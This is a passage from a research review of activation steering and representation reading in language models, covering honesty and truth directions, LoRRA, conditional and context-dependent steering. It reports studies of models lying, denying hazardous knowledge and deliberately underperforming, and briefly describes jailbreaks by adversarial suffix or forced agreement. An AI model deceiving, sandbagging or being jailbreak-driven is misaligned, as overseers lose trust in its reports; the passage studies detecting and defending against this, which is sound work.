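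Logistic regression predicted utility best, but adding or removing its direction had little effect. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction predicted and steered well, yet removing it made no noticeable difference, so the model evidently had other ways to represent utility. The mean difference did best across the three tests, and PCA and clustering also did well. Li and colleagues had similarly found that, for truthfulness, the mean difference steered better than the probe's own direction. Logistic regression's direction probably has less effect because the method can use any feature that helps separate the two groups, including features that later layers don't use.

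The manipulation test also has a weakness, because it relies on a sentiment classifier, which measures how cheerful a text sounds. A direction for cheerful wording would pass the test even if it were unrelated to the model's judgement of what is good for people.

### Does the model know the answer and lie?

Zou and colleagues drew the bold conclusion from the TruthfulQA results that most of the low standard score is due to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives answers that go against its internal concept of truth. They also suggested that larger models may be less honest, since accuracy under the rating method rises from 32.2% to 59.2% between the 7B and 70B models while the standard score hardly changes.

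The gap doesn't show that the model is hiding what it knows. The standard MC1 test measures the probability the model assigns to several prewritten answers, rather than having it write its own, and a myth that people often repeat is a probable sentence. One explanation *TruthfulQA* (2021) gives for larger models doing worse on the benchmark is that they had learned the patterns of their training text better. When Zou and colleagues prompted the 70B model to rate the answers, it favoured the correct one in most cases. If the model were hiding its knowledge, we would expect it to do so there too.

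Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this kind of gap in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared each model's answers and confidence with a probe's on three sets of questions. Only cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong could count as deception, and these were common on just one of the three sets, where the probe also made many mistakes. More often, either the probe or the model had low confidence. On a set of science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's 88.6%, but combining them gave 90.5%. If the probe were simply revealing answers that the model didn't output, adding the model's answers shouldn't have helped. Liu and colleagues used neither chat models nor TruthfulQA, so their result offers another explanation for the gap Zou and colleagues found but doesn't prove it.

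A representation of truth also differs from a representation of lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility of a feature that separates true from false statements no matter who made them. It would be useful to a lie detector, but it would respond in the same way to a lie, an honest mistake and a false sentence in the user's question. The truthfulness direction may well be such a feature, since Zou and colleagues found it by asking the model to judge answers it was given. Steering towards honesty raised the standard score, but a vector that makes common myths less probable would have that effect whether or not the model had been lying.

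Showing that a model lies requires independent evidence of what it believes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of belief from a benchmark called Liars' Bench, in which a model believes whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. A lie is then a statement that contradicts such a belief.

### How far the directions generalise

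Later studies cast doubt on the idea that models have one consistent internal concept of truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple facts about cities at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes classified these facts almost perfectly but misclassified nearly every negated sentence, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". This problem disappeared in the middle layers, but even there, probes for simple facts failed on statements that required counting.

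The same study is relevant to the LAT template, which asks the model for a judgement. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, they found truth directions almost at right angles to those from the statement alone, at least for simple facts. But differently worded questions gave closely matching directions, and asking sometimes helped a probe trained on arithmetic work on facts. These results support asking for a judgement, but they also suggest that the direction partly reflects the act of judging.

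In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found both general and specialised truth directions in the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes for one type of truth usually worked for others, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on answers the model had changed to agree with the user. They also failed to tell true replies from false ones when the prompt used Zou and colleagues' wording, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

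This general direction was good for reading but not for steering. When Ying and colleagues added it to the activations of a smaller Llama model, it slightly lowered the model's preference for correct answers, whereas most of the specialised directions slightly raised it. Researchers are still studying whether correctness lies along a single direction, according to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026).

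In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct re-test of the honesty direction. They rebuilt it for Llama 3.3 70B and tested both it and their own new probe on true and false answers in five situations. The scores are AUROCs for telling true answers from false ones.

| Situation | Zou and colleagues' honesty direction | New probe |
|---|---|---|
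| False answers from a persona such as a flat-earther, true ones from the normal assistant | 0.921 | 0.980 |
| Both answers placed after the persona's prompt | 0.824 | 0.976 |
| Earlier examples make the false answer more probable | 0.588 | 1.000 |
| The persona privately believes the false answer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The true answer breaks an instruction | 0.069 | 1.000 |

In the last situation, the model might be told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which has the wrong brackets, and the false answer is "[11]", which has the right ones. The false answer almost always scored as more honest on the honesty direction, so the direction was tracking obedience far more than truth. The original training pairs could partly explain this, because a true statement obeys the instruction to be honest and disobeys the instruction to be dishonest. They can't be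 the whole explanation, since probes trained on plain facts without such instructions failed in the same way.

von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe partly on examples in which the prompt demands a wrong answer, so that truth and obedience came apart. Its perfect scores in the last three rows are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to deal with those problems. Its results with personas are more impressive, since it had seen none in training. Other new probes also do much better than the early ones on some kinds of lie. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes detected politically motivated falsehoods with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model, but a probe for a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics only reached 0.63.

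A model's lies about what it knows are especially hard to detect. Liars' Bench includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does know. Al Zami and colleagues report that a probe trained on Zou and colleagues' instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.12 on these cases in Llama 3.3 70B, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe from the middle layer ranked the lies well, but it caught none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

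"I do not know the answer" is the same sentence whether it is true or false, so Al Zami and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks knowledge instead of honesty. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The researchers put the same denial after each question and took the mean difference between the two sets. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third.

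## How did Zou and colleagues use directions to change a model's output?

Zou and colleagues first tried steering with the honesty direction on single prompts. Their model normally names Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but after they subtracted the direction from its activations, it gave a false answer. When they told the model to lie and added the direction, it gave a true answer. They report that this always worked but don't say how many prompts they tried.

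For larger tests, Zou and colleagues had to decide which vector to apply, how to apply it, and at which layers. They call what they apply a controller, and they compared three kinds.

### A fixed vector or a fresh one

The simplest controller is the reading vector. The researcher finds it once and adds it to the activations at the chosen layers for every later input, which takes almost no extra computation. The drawback is that every input gets the same shift, even if answering a question about vaccines truthfully involves somewhat different activations from answering one about the moon landing.

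A contrast vector is specific to the input. The software runs the same text with two opposed instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtracts one activation from the other at each layer it is going to edit:

v_contrast = R(M, l, x⁺) − R(M, l, x⁻)

Here R(M, l, x) is the activation of model M at layer l for input x, and x⁺ and x⁻ are that input with the truthful and untruthful instructions, respectively. The software then adds a fraction of the difference between the activations for x⁺ and x⁻ to the activation for the input without either instruction. In Activation Addition, by contrast, the two prompts don't contain the user's question, so it uses the same vector for every question.

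Zou and colleagues found that telling a model to be more truthful did not raise its standard TruthfulQA score. A contrast vector comes from much the same instruction but can have a stronger effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they added a quarter of the contrast vector at ten layers, every third one from 10 to 37. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so the ten additions could total more than the whole difference between the activations produced by the two contrasting instructions.

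According to *CircuitSteer* (2026), editing several layers can help because later layers can compensate for a single edit and bring the residual stream back towards its unsteered state. But multiple edits can also interfere with each other. Suppose the software computes contrast vectors for layers 10 and 13 in advance, on the unedited model. By layer 13, the activation already reflects the edit at layer 10 and its effects on the layers in between. The second vector was computed without these changes, so it may be too strong, too weak or point in a slightly wrong direction. Zou and colleagues warn that it may lose some of its effect. They therefore edit the earliest layer first, compute the contrast vector for the next one with that edit in place, and continue upwards.

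The interference can be much worse when the vectors represent different properties. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, steered several personality traits at once, each at its own layer. When they found every direction from unsteered activations, the text became incoherent before the traits changed much. They solved this by finding each new direction from a mixture of unsteered activations and activations shifted by the earlier vectors.

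Recomputing the vectors seems to matter less when only a few layers are edited to change one property. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, steered five models on two-choice questions about traits such as conscientiousness. They either edited three layers at once or edited them one at a time, recomputing the vectors and choosing the next layer after each edit. When they used their own method of choosing layers, the average scores from the two approaches differed by less than half a percentage point in four models, and recomputing lowered the score by 2.4 points in the fifth. Editing ten layers leaves more room for the edits to interfere with each other, so recomputing may still have been necessary for contrast vectors.

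The main drawback of contrast vectors is the extra computation they need. The model has to process every input with each of the two instructions and again without them, which Zou and colleagues say takes more than three times the normal computation. This would be acceptable in an experiment but expensive in a chatbot with millions of users.

### Training the push into the weights

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves most of that cost into a short training run. It uses low-rank adapters, a common tool for cheap fine-tuning. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), an adapter changes the output of a weight matrix θ₀ from θ₀x to

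y = θ₀x + θ_B θ_A x

Training leaves the original matrix θ₀ unchanged and adjusts only θ_A and θ_B. These matrices are thin because θ_A reduces the input to a few numbers, and θ_B expands them again. The count of those numbers is called the rank. A θ₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while θ_A and θ_B together hold 65,536 at rank 8. After training, one can add the product θ_Bθ_A to θ₀ and run the model at its usual speed.

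Developers normally train adapters to make a model produce certain texts. In LoRRA, the goal is a certain activation. For each training example, the frozen original model processes the text three times: plain, with the truthful instruction and with the untruthful one. From these runs the software computes a target for each chosen layer:

r_target = R(M, l, x) + α·v_contrast + β·v_reading

The target is the original activation for the plain text, shifted by α times the contrast vector and, optionally, β times a reading vector. The adapted model sees only the plain text. Training adjusts the adapters to bring its activation, r_adapted, close to the target:

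loss = Σ ‖m·(r_adapted − r_target)‖₂

The bars stand for the length of the difference, and the sum runs over the target layers and the training examples. The mask m is 0 for tokens before the reply and 1 for tokens in it, so the loss includes only activations during the reply. If the loss reached zero, the adapted model would have the same activations at those layers and tokens as if someone had shifted each one directly.

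For honesty, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0, which leaves the reading vector out. They attached rank-8 adapters to two of the attention matrices in each chosen layer and trained them for 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, or at most 1,280 examples. The examples were ordinary instructions and replies from the Alpaca dataset. Nobody had to label the replies as honest or dishonest, or write better ones, because the training signal came entirely from the two added instructions.

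The adapter's contribution, θ_Bθ_A x, varies with the input x, so LoRRA can steer the model differently on different questions without computing a contrast vector for each. But LoRRA is a form of fine-tuning, so once the adapters are merged into the weights, an operator can't simply strengthen the effect for the next request, as they could with a vector.

### Adding, sharpening and removing

Zou and colleagues used three operations to apply a vector. Two of them are the basic edits from the first section, adding the vector and projecting it out. The third, which they call piece-wise, depends on the activation's present reading:

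R' = R + sign(R·v)v

R is the activation, and sign(R·v) is 1 if the reading along v is positive and −1 if it is negative. The table shows what each operation does to two readings when v has length one and the steering strength is 1.5.

| Operation | A reading of 2 becomes | A reading of −2 becomes | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 3.5 | −0.5 | Strengthening a property in every input |
| Piece-wise | 3.5 | −3.5 | Exaggerating a distinction the model already makes |
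| Projecting out | 0 | 0 | Testing whether the model needs the direction |

Adding a direction suits honesty, which people presumably want in every answer. It is less suitable for a property such as the harmfulness of a request, because adding a harmfulness direction to every request also makes harmless ones register as more harmful, and the model may then refuse them. The piece-wise rule instead pushes apart requests that the model already represents differently.

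The rule can't correct a mistake, though. If a harmless request has a slightly positive reading, the rule makes it look more harmful. The rule also changes abruptly at zero, raising a reading of 0.01 by the full 1.5 and lowering a reading of −0.01 by the same amount. It assumes that zero is the right dividing line between the two groups, whereas some later conditional methods, such as those in *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, take the line from a trained classifier.

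### Results on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues tested their controllers on MC1 with its standard scoring. They included a variant of Activation Addition that worked better than the original in their tests.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B (%) | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation Addition (variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
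| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

Zou and colleagues kept the benchmark out of the data they used to prepare these methods. They found the reading vector and trained LoRRA on the Alpaca dataset, and they chose the layers and strength for the contrast vector using a few questions and answers that a model had written. The larger model's improvement of 18.1 percentage points is therefore unlikely to come from tuning on the test questions.

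The two controllers that adapt to the input did much better than the fixed ones, as one would expect if the truthful and untruthful instructions change the activations differently for different questions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to the input, because the methods also differ in strength and in how they affect each layer, and the contrast vector used three times as much computation.

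The table doesn't compare these results with random vectors, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller gains could come from disturbing the model in any direction. The larger gains are probably too big to explain this way, because random directions barely helped in Li and colleagues' TruthfulQA test.

Answer style may have contributed to this result, as it may have to the readings. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice questions without seeing the questions. A vector that made the typical style of a correct answer more probable would therefore raise the score. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a model can also look for the odd one out if it sees all the options together, but that shortcut was not available under the scoring that Zou and colleagues used, where the model processes one answer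 at a time. The benchmark's creators also found that nearly all the models they tested did better on a new version with only two options, which suggests that they were not relying on clues from the extra options.

LoRRA training for honesty also raised the 13B model's average accuracy on three sets of science questions. Wrong answers about elementary science are unlikely to be lies, so the training may have made correct answers more probable in general. Part of the gain may come from selection, since Zou and colleagues chose the best stage of training by its score on held-out questions from one of the three sets.

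*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty more directly. Like Liars' Bench, it counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's consistent answers to prompts that give it no reason to lie. LoRRA raised the honesty score of LLaMA-2-7B by 6.6%, less than the 12.2% gain from a plain instruction to be honest and truthful. LoRRA worked better than the instruction on the 13B model, raising its score by 13.1% compared with 8.8%. Both models still lied fairly often.

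Honesty steering also works on a larger and newer model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B gave honest answers to 53.6% of MASK's prompts without steering and to 77.1% with a fixed honesty vector. Two methods that edit activations selectively reached 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest when the model had to report a fact it knew or was given in the prompt, and smaller in scenarios less like those used to develop the vectors, such as questions about statistics.

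### Harmful requests and conditional edits

The harmfulness experiment is the main example of the piece-wise rule. Zou and colleagues used LAT to find a direction in Vicuna-13B that separated 64 harmful instructions from 64 harmless ones, which came from a different collection. The direction classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with more than 90% accuracy.

They then added two kinds of jailbreak, text meant to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. One tells the model to start its reply by agreeing. The other is an adversarial suffix, a string of near-nonsense that a computer search has found to work. The readings remained more than 90% accurate even though the model now often complied, so the jailbreaks evidently did not work by making the requests look harmless along this direction. It is less clear whether the direction represents only harm, since the two collections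 may also differ in style.

Zou and colleagues tested whether the direction could restore refusals by running the model on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless instructions the model followed, then the percentage of harmful ones it refused.

| Method | No jailbreak | Told to start by agreeing | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 94 / 99 | 98 / 65 | 98 / 16 |
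| Adding | 86 / 99 | 95 / 78 | 92 / 81 |
| Piece-wise | 88 / 99 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 83 |

Under the adversarial suffix, the combined score, which is the average of the two numbers, rose from 56.6% without control to 87.2% with the piece-wise rule. Almost all of the increase came from harmful requests that the model would otherwise have followed.

The piece-wise rule's advantage over plain addition is much smaller. Under the suffix, addition had a combined score of 86.4%, and with 250 instructions of each kind, the two methods differed by about five refusals. The rule did clearly better only when the jailbreak told the model to agree, where the model refused about 15 more harmful requests than with addition. But without any jailbreak, the rule reduced the share of harmless instructions the model followed from 94% to 88%, perhaps because the rule exaggerates wrong readings as well as right ones.

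Zou and colleagues tested steering against a ready-made attack suffix that works on many models. They did not search for a new suffix against the steered model, as a determined attacker could if its weights were public. Their result shows that steering can block a known attack, but an attack designed to get around the steering may still succeed.

### Memorised quotations and biased case descriptions

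The memorisation experiment has better controls. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which is a problem if the passages are private or copyrighted. Zou and colleagues looked for a direction that separates famous quotations from imitations written by GPT-4, and another that separates the openings of famous books from imitations. They then gave LLaMA-2-13B the beginnings of more than 100 well-known quotations and counted how many it completed exactly.

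| Edit | Direction from quotations (exact, %) | Direction from book openings (exact, %) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Adding a shuffled version of the vector | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| Adding the vector | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Subtracting the vector | 47.6 | 37.9 |

The shuffled vector contains the same numbers in a random order, so it has the same length but points in a different direction. It made little difference, which shows that the drop after subtraction depends on the direction. The direction from book openings worked best even though the test used quotations, so that direction isn't specific to one kind of text.

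Subtracting a vector could also prevent exact copying by damaging the model's knowledge, so Zou and colleagues asked the model for the years of well-known historical events. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.2%. They conclude that the direction tracks rote memory of particular passages rather than facts about the world. One test of dates is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it rules out the simplest kind of damage.

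To study bias, Zou and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-Chat-13B to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The model made the patient a woman 97% of the time and a Black woman 60% of the time. They found a bias direction from pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical statements about race, and subtracting it lowered the figures to 55% and 13%. As they subtracted more of it, mentions of women and men levelled off at about half each, although the direction came only from examples about race. They suggest that the model has one representation for several kinds of bias. However, the test counts mentions, so a model that left race out of its descriptions more often would also score better. A doctor would also want the descriptions to match the real mix of patients, which may not be an even split.

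### Choosing layers and strengths

All these results depend on which layers the researchers edited and how strongly. In the 7B model, Zou and colleagues attached the LoRRA adapters only to layers between 10 and 18 because training later layers was unstable. In the 13B model, they attached them to layers as late as 37. Settings that work well for one concept may also work poorly for another, since *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the layers where steering works depend heavily on the concept.

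Even a plausible rule for choosing which layers to steer can make the results worse. Nguyen and colleagues steered the three layers of a small Qwen model where the activations of the two groups were easiest to tell apart, and the average probability of the intended answers fell from 64.3% without steering to 56.4%. The strength is also hard to set. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), finding a good one has usually meant generating complete outputs at many strengths and comparing them, which takes a lot of time and compute. Even after a successful demonstration, a user with a new model or concept still has to find settings that work.

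The control experiments also covered a narrow range of models, all from the LLaMA family and with 7 to 33 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues read the truthfulness direction in a 70-billion-parameter model but reported control results only for the 7B and 13B models.

Zou and colleagues gave no numbers for some of their demonstrations. In one, they used a direction to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model still placed the Louvre in Paris. In another, they increased or decreased how much a model wrote about dogs. These examples show that such edits are possible, but not how often they succeed or what else they change. Other experiments included numbers. Emotion directions changed how often a model complied with requests, and LoRRA changed models' scores in text-adventure games.

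## What other ways are there to build and apply a steering vector?

Zou and colleagues built their vectors from a few dozen contrasting prompts and usually added them at a fixed strength. Some later methods get the vector in other ways, such as training it on the model's output or taking it from a part that the network already contains. Others keep the vector but let the strength vary with the input, or even from one token to the next.

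### Averaging over many answers

Most researchers still start from the mean difference. Its best-known version is Contrastive Activation Addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024. As Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, describe it, the method needs a set of prompts that each come with two replies, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The software runs the model on both versions, records an activation from each, and averages the differences:

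v = (1/N) Σ [h(pᵢ, rᵢ⁺) − h(pᵢ, rᵢ⁻)]

Here pᵢ is one of N prompts, and rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻ are its two replies. Rimsky and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the two replies differed only in the letter of the chosen answer. They reported that their vectors changed Llama 2's behaviour even when the model had also been fine-tuned or given a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

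*Selective Steering* (2026) gives the formula as the difference of the averages, which equals the average of the differences. Pairing the replies helps because it keeps the two groups alike in topic and wording, but it doesn't change the arithmetic.

The mean difference is also the solution to a small optimisation problem. If m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two groups, it is the direction ξ that maximises

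(ξ·(m₊ − m₋))² / (ξ·ξ)

so the averages lie farther apart along it than along any other direction. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a physics study that steers a network that generates pairs of muons, points out a weakness of this criterion. It ignores individual pairs, so large differences can cancel in the average. If a polite reply to a stranger and a polite reply to a friend differ from rude ones in opposite ways along some direction, the mean difference shows nothing there. The average also keeps anything else that separates the two groups. Zhang and colleagues add that the method depends heavily on the quality of the pairs, and that noise in them is almost unavoidable.

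### Training a vector on the output

The mean difference is calculated from activations alone, without using the text the model then writes. Researchers can instead freeze the model's weights and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the model produces the right output. Subramani and colleagues did this to recover single sentences. To get a behaviour that works across many prompts, researchers use a different loss.

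In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026), a researcher at Columbia University, trains vectors to make example replies more probable, with a penalty for changing the model too much. An objective of this kind has the form

loss = −Σ log p_v(y_t | x, y_<t) + λ·KL(p_v, p₀)

where p_v gives the next-token probabilities with the vector added and p₀ gives them without it. The first term falls as the example reply y becomes more probable. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. If the unsteered model gives two words even odds and the steered model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. The number λ sets how much such changes cost.

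Cao and colleagues (2024) trained on preferences instead. Each of their examples has a wanted reply r⁺ and an unwanted reply r⁻, and the loss is

−log σ(d·β·[log(p_dv(r⁺)/p₀(r⁺)) − log(p_dv(r⁻)/p₀(r⁻))])

Here σ is the sigmoid function, β is a constant, and d is chosen at random as 1 or −1. Training adds the vector and favours the wanted reply when d is 1, and subtracts the vector and favours the unwanted reply when d is −1. This trains the vector to work in both directions, which a mean difference may not do. For example, subtracting the cheese vector changed the maze agent's path, but adding it had no effect. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Wu and colleagues also trained for both promotion and suppression but dropped the comparison with p₀.

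Neither loss suits a task where only the final answer can be right or wrong. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors trained for mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model samples several solutions to a problem, and training makes a solution more probable if its reward is above the average of the others and less probable if it is below. Training a vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually improved the model's score across six mathematics benchmarks. When the model sampled its answers, no single-layer vector did as well as vectors at all layers together, but several did when the model always chose the most probable token.

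Hewitt writes that trained vectors "just work better at steering while maintaining quality", citing the papers by Cao and by Wu and colleagues along with his own comparison, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. In that title, the form is the edit, such as adding one vector, and the estimator is the procedure that finds the vector. If a mean difference fails to produce a behaviour, a different vector of the same form may still succeed.

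This makes sense, since gradient descent optimises for what the test measures. But a trained vector may be harder to interpret. Hewitt trained one that steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, so a vector that works doesn't have to represent a single concept.

Applying a trained vector takes no more computation than applying an averaged one. *On representation steering* puts the extra computation at about 0.0002% for a typical 7-billion-parameter model. The effort goes into training the vector and writing or collecting the example replies.

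### Features and neurons

Instead of building a vector for one behaviour, researchers can also look for one in a large dictionary of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on a model's activations, that provides such a dictionary. It turns each activation h into a long list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ, a weighted sum of the features' directions. Training minimises

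‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation and the second pushes the autoencoder to use few features. Neither term mentions any behaviour, so the researcher has to find a suitable feature afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues did this for personality traits. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in, for example, extraversion, and kept the features that were active much more often on one side. They then steered with each candidate i, using the vector

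v = a·φᵢ·dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and φᵢ is the highest value that the feature reached during training. A strength a of 1 thus pushes the model about as hard as its own most extreme activation on that feature. They tried strengths from −5 to 5 and kept only features whose effect on the text grew steadily with the strength. The last step was necessary because some features responded strongly to a trait in the input and had little effect on the output.

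A feature's description is a poor guide to how steering with it changes the model's answer. Researchers writing in Anthropic's interpretability publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. On a given prompt, only one feature in each group changed the answer when they reversed its sign. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", they show three features that all seem to represent blue.

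Zhang and colleagues report that their features steer more stably than Contrastive Activation Addition, but Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. The difficulty of choosing features may help explain this disagreement.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) combines the two approaches. It collects activations from positive and negative examples, pairs each with its nearest neighbour in the other group, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences instead of on ordinary activations. The autoencoder's dictionary then contains candidate components of steering vectors that researchers can test separately. This addresses a problem with the mean difference, which combines several components into one vector.

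A network also comes with a dictionary of its own. The feed-forward part of each layer computes a list of numbers, one per neuron, and multiplies each number nⱼ by a fixed vector wⱼ. It adds the results to the residual stream:

h after = h before + Σ nⱼ·wⱼ

Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, wⱼ, in an amount that depends on the context. Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. To steer with a neuron, a researcher adds wⱼ at a chosen strength, regardless of the neuron's value. This requires no further training because the model's original training already produced the vector. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons with an AI agent or a simple similarity search, and found that they steer about as well as trained methods.

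Many interpretability researchers had given up on single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add instead of what activates them. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is active both for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about who wrote the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For steering, what a neuron adds matters more than what activates it, because the researcher decides when to add it.

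Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates directions inside a model into words the model is likely to produce. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, ran the tool in reverse on a small Qwen model and obtained steering vectors from a few words, with no example texts. The method worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but it was brittle for behaviours that a few words can't capture.

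### Steering only when a condition holds

However good the vector, adding it to every input can do damage, as when Zou and colleagues' harmfulness direction made Vicuna refuse more harmless requests. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Lee and colleagues used one vector to decide whether to intervene and another to intervene. In simplified form, their rule is

h' = h + g·a·v

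where g is 1 if the activation matches a condition vector c closely enough, and 0 otherwise. If c tracks requests about hate speech and v produces refusals, the model refuses those requests and its activations stay exactly as they were for everything else. Zou and colleagues' piece-wise rule, by contrast, edits every input and uses the same direction for both jobs.

Using separate directions to detect a property and to produce it helps because, as earlier experiments showed, the best direction for detecting it is often not the best one for producing it. But the rule depends on c detecting the property reliably, so the honesty direction that scored bracketed falsehoods as more honest than the truth would be a bad choice for c.

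An on/off decision is also crude for borderline cases. Hsu and colleagues tested a later variant, DSAS, that replaces g with a probe's output, a number between 0 and 1. Across three kinds of steering vector and four models, its average scores were within five percentage points of fixed-strength steering, sometimes above and sometimes below. But nearly every prompt in the test called for steering, so a method that can weaken or withhold steering had little to gain.

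### Letting the strength depend on the context

Hsu and colleagues' own method, Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), computes a new strength for each token at each layer:

h' = h + (c·h + b)·v

The steering vector v stays fixed and comes from a probe or a mean difference. The steering strength is the dot product of the sensing vector c and the current activation, plus a constant b. For example, with c = (−1, 0, 1) and b = 1, the activation (2, −1, 3) gets a strength of 2, while (3, −1, 0) gets −2, so the rule pushes it in the direction opposite to v. If c is all zeros, the rule reduces to ordinary steering with strength b.

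Hsu and colleagues learn c and b by gradient descent, from only ten prompts with example replies per task. The loss is the negative log probability of those replies:

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t; c, b)

This resembles the likelihood objective for trained vectors, except that the direction is fixed and training adjusts only how far to move along it. For a 70-billion-parameter model, setting the strengths this way took 218 seconds on average, compared with 10,604 seconds for the usual search over many strengths.

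The method was tested on 11 tasks, such as step-by-step reasoning, translation and avoiding repetition, with no task instructions in the prompt. The table gives average scores in per cent, with random directions as a control.

| Model | Probe direction, fixed strength | Probe direction, context-dependent strength | Random direction, fixed strength | Random direction, context-dependent strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
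| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 22.9 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 83.6 | 24.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 88.0 | 35.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1 | 86.5 | 32.0 | 72.4 |

The gains came mostly from tasks where the right push changes as the reply goes on. Averaged over the four models, the score for avoiding repetition rose from 58.5% to 93.8%, and the score for step-by-step mathematics rose from 42% to 76%. The score for positive sentiment hardly changed, going from 86% to 87.5%, and the score for overly complex vocabulary fell slightly. A reply that should be cheerful throughout needs much the same push at every token. Some of the improvement may come from CLAS setting a separate strength for each layer, while the fixed version used one strength for all layers.

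Surprisingly, a random direction with a context-dependent strength beat a probe's direction with a fixed strength on Qwen. The sensing vectors contain as many numbers as the activations at every layer, so training can evidently store much of the task in the rule that sets the strength. A high score with CLAS is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself represents the behaviour.

The same experiments also bear on Hewitt's claim about trained vectors. Hsu and colleagues tested ReFT, a light form of fine-tuning that uses the example replies to learn one direction per layer and how far to move along it. Over ten of the tasks, ReFT beat fixed-strength steering by roughly 10 to 13 points on three of the four models. But CLAS, using the probe's direction, beat ReFT on all but the smallest model. In these tests, much of the advantage of training seems to come from learning the strength, and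 an ordinary direction may be good enough once the strength is right. Hsu and colleagues did not test the preference objectives that Hewitt cites.

CLAS can also steer different parts of one reply in different ways, whereas a single fixed strength can only push the entire reply one way. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B filled in a structured form. Steering made one field more positive and another more negative, and left the format and a third, copied field unchanged.

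Another way to set the strength is to look at the model's output. Hsu and colleagues describe a method called Dyn that runs the model with and without steering at each token and uses the divergence between the two predictions, up to a limit, as the strength:

a_t = min(KL(p_steered, p_original), limit)

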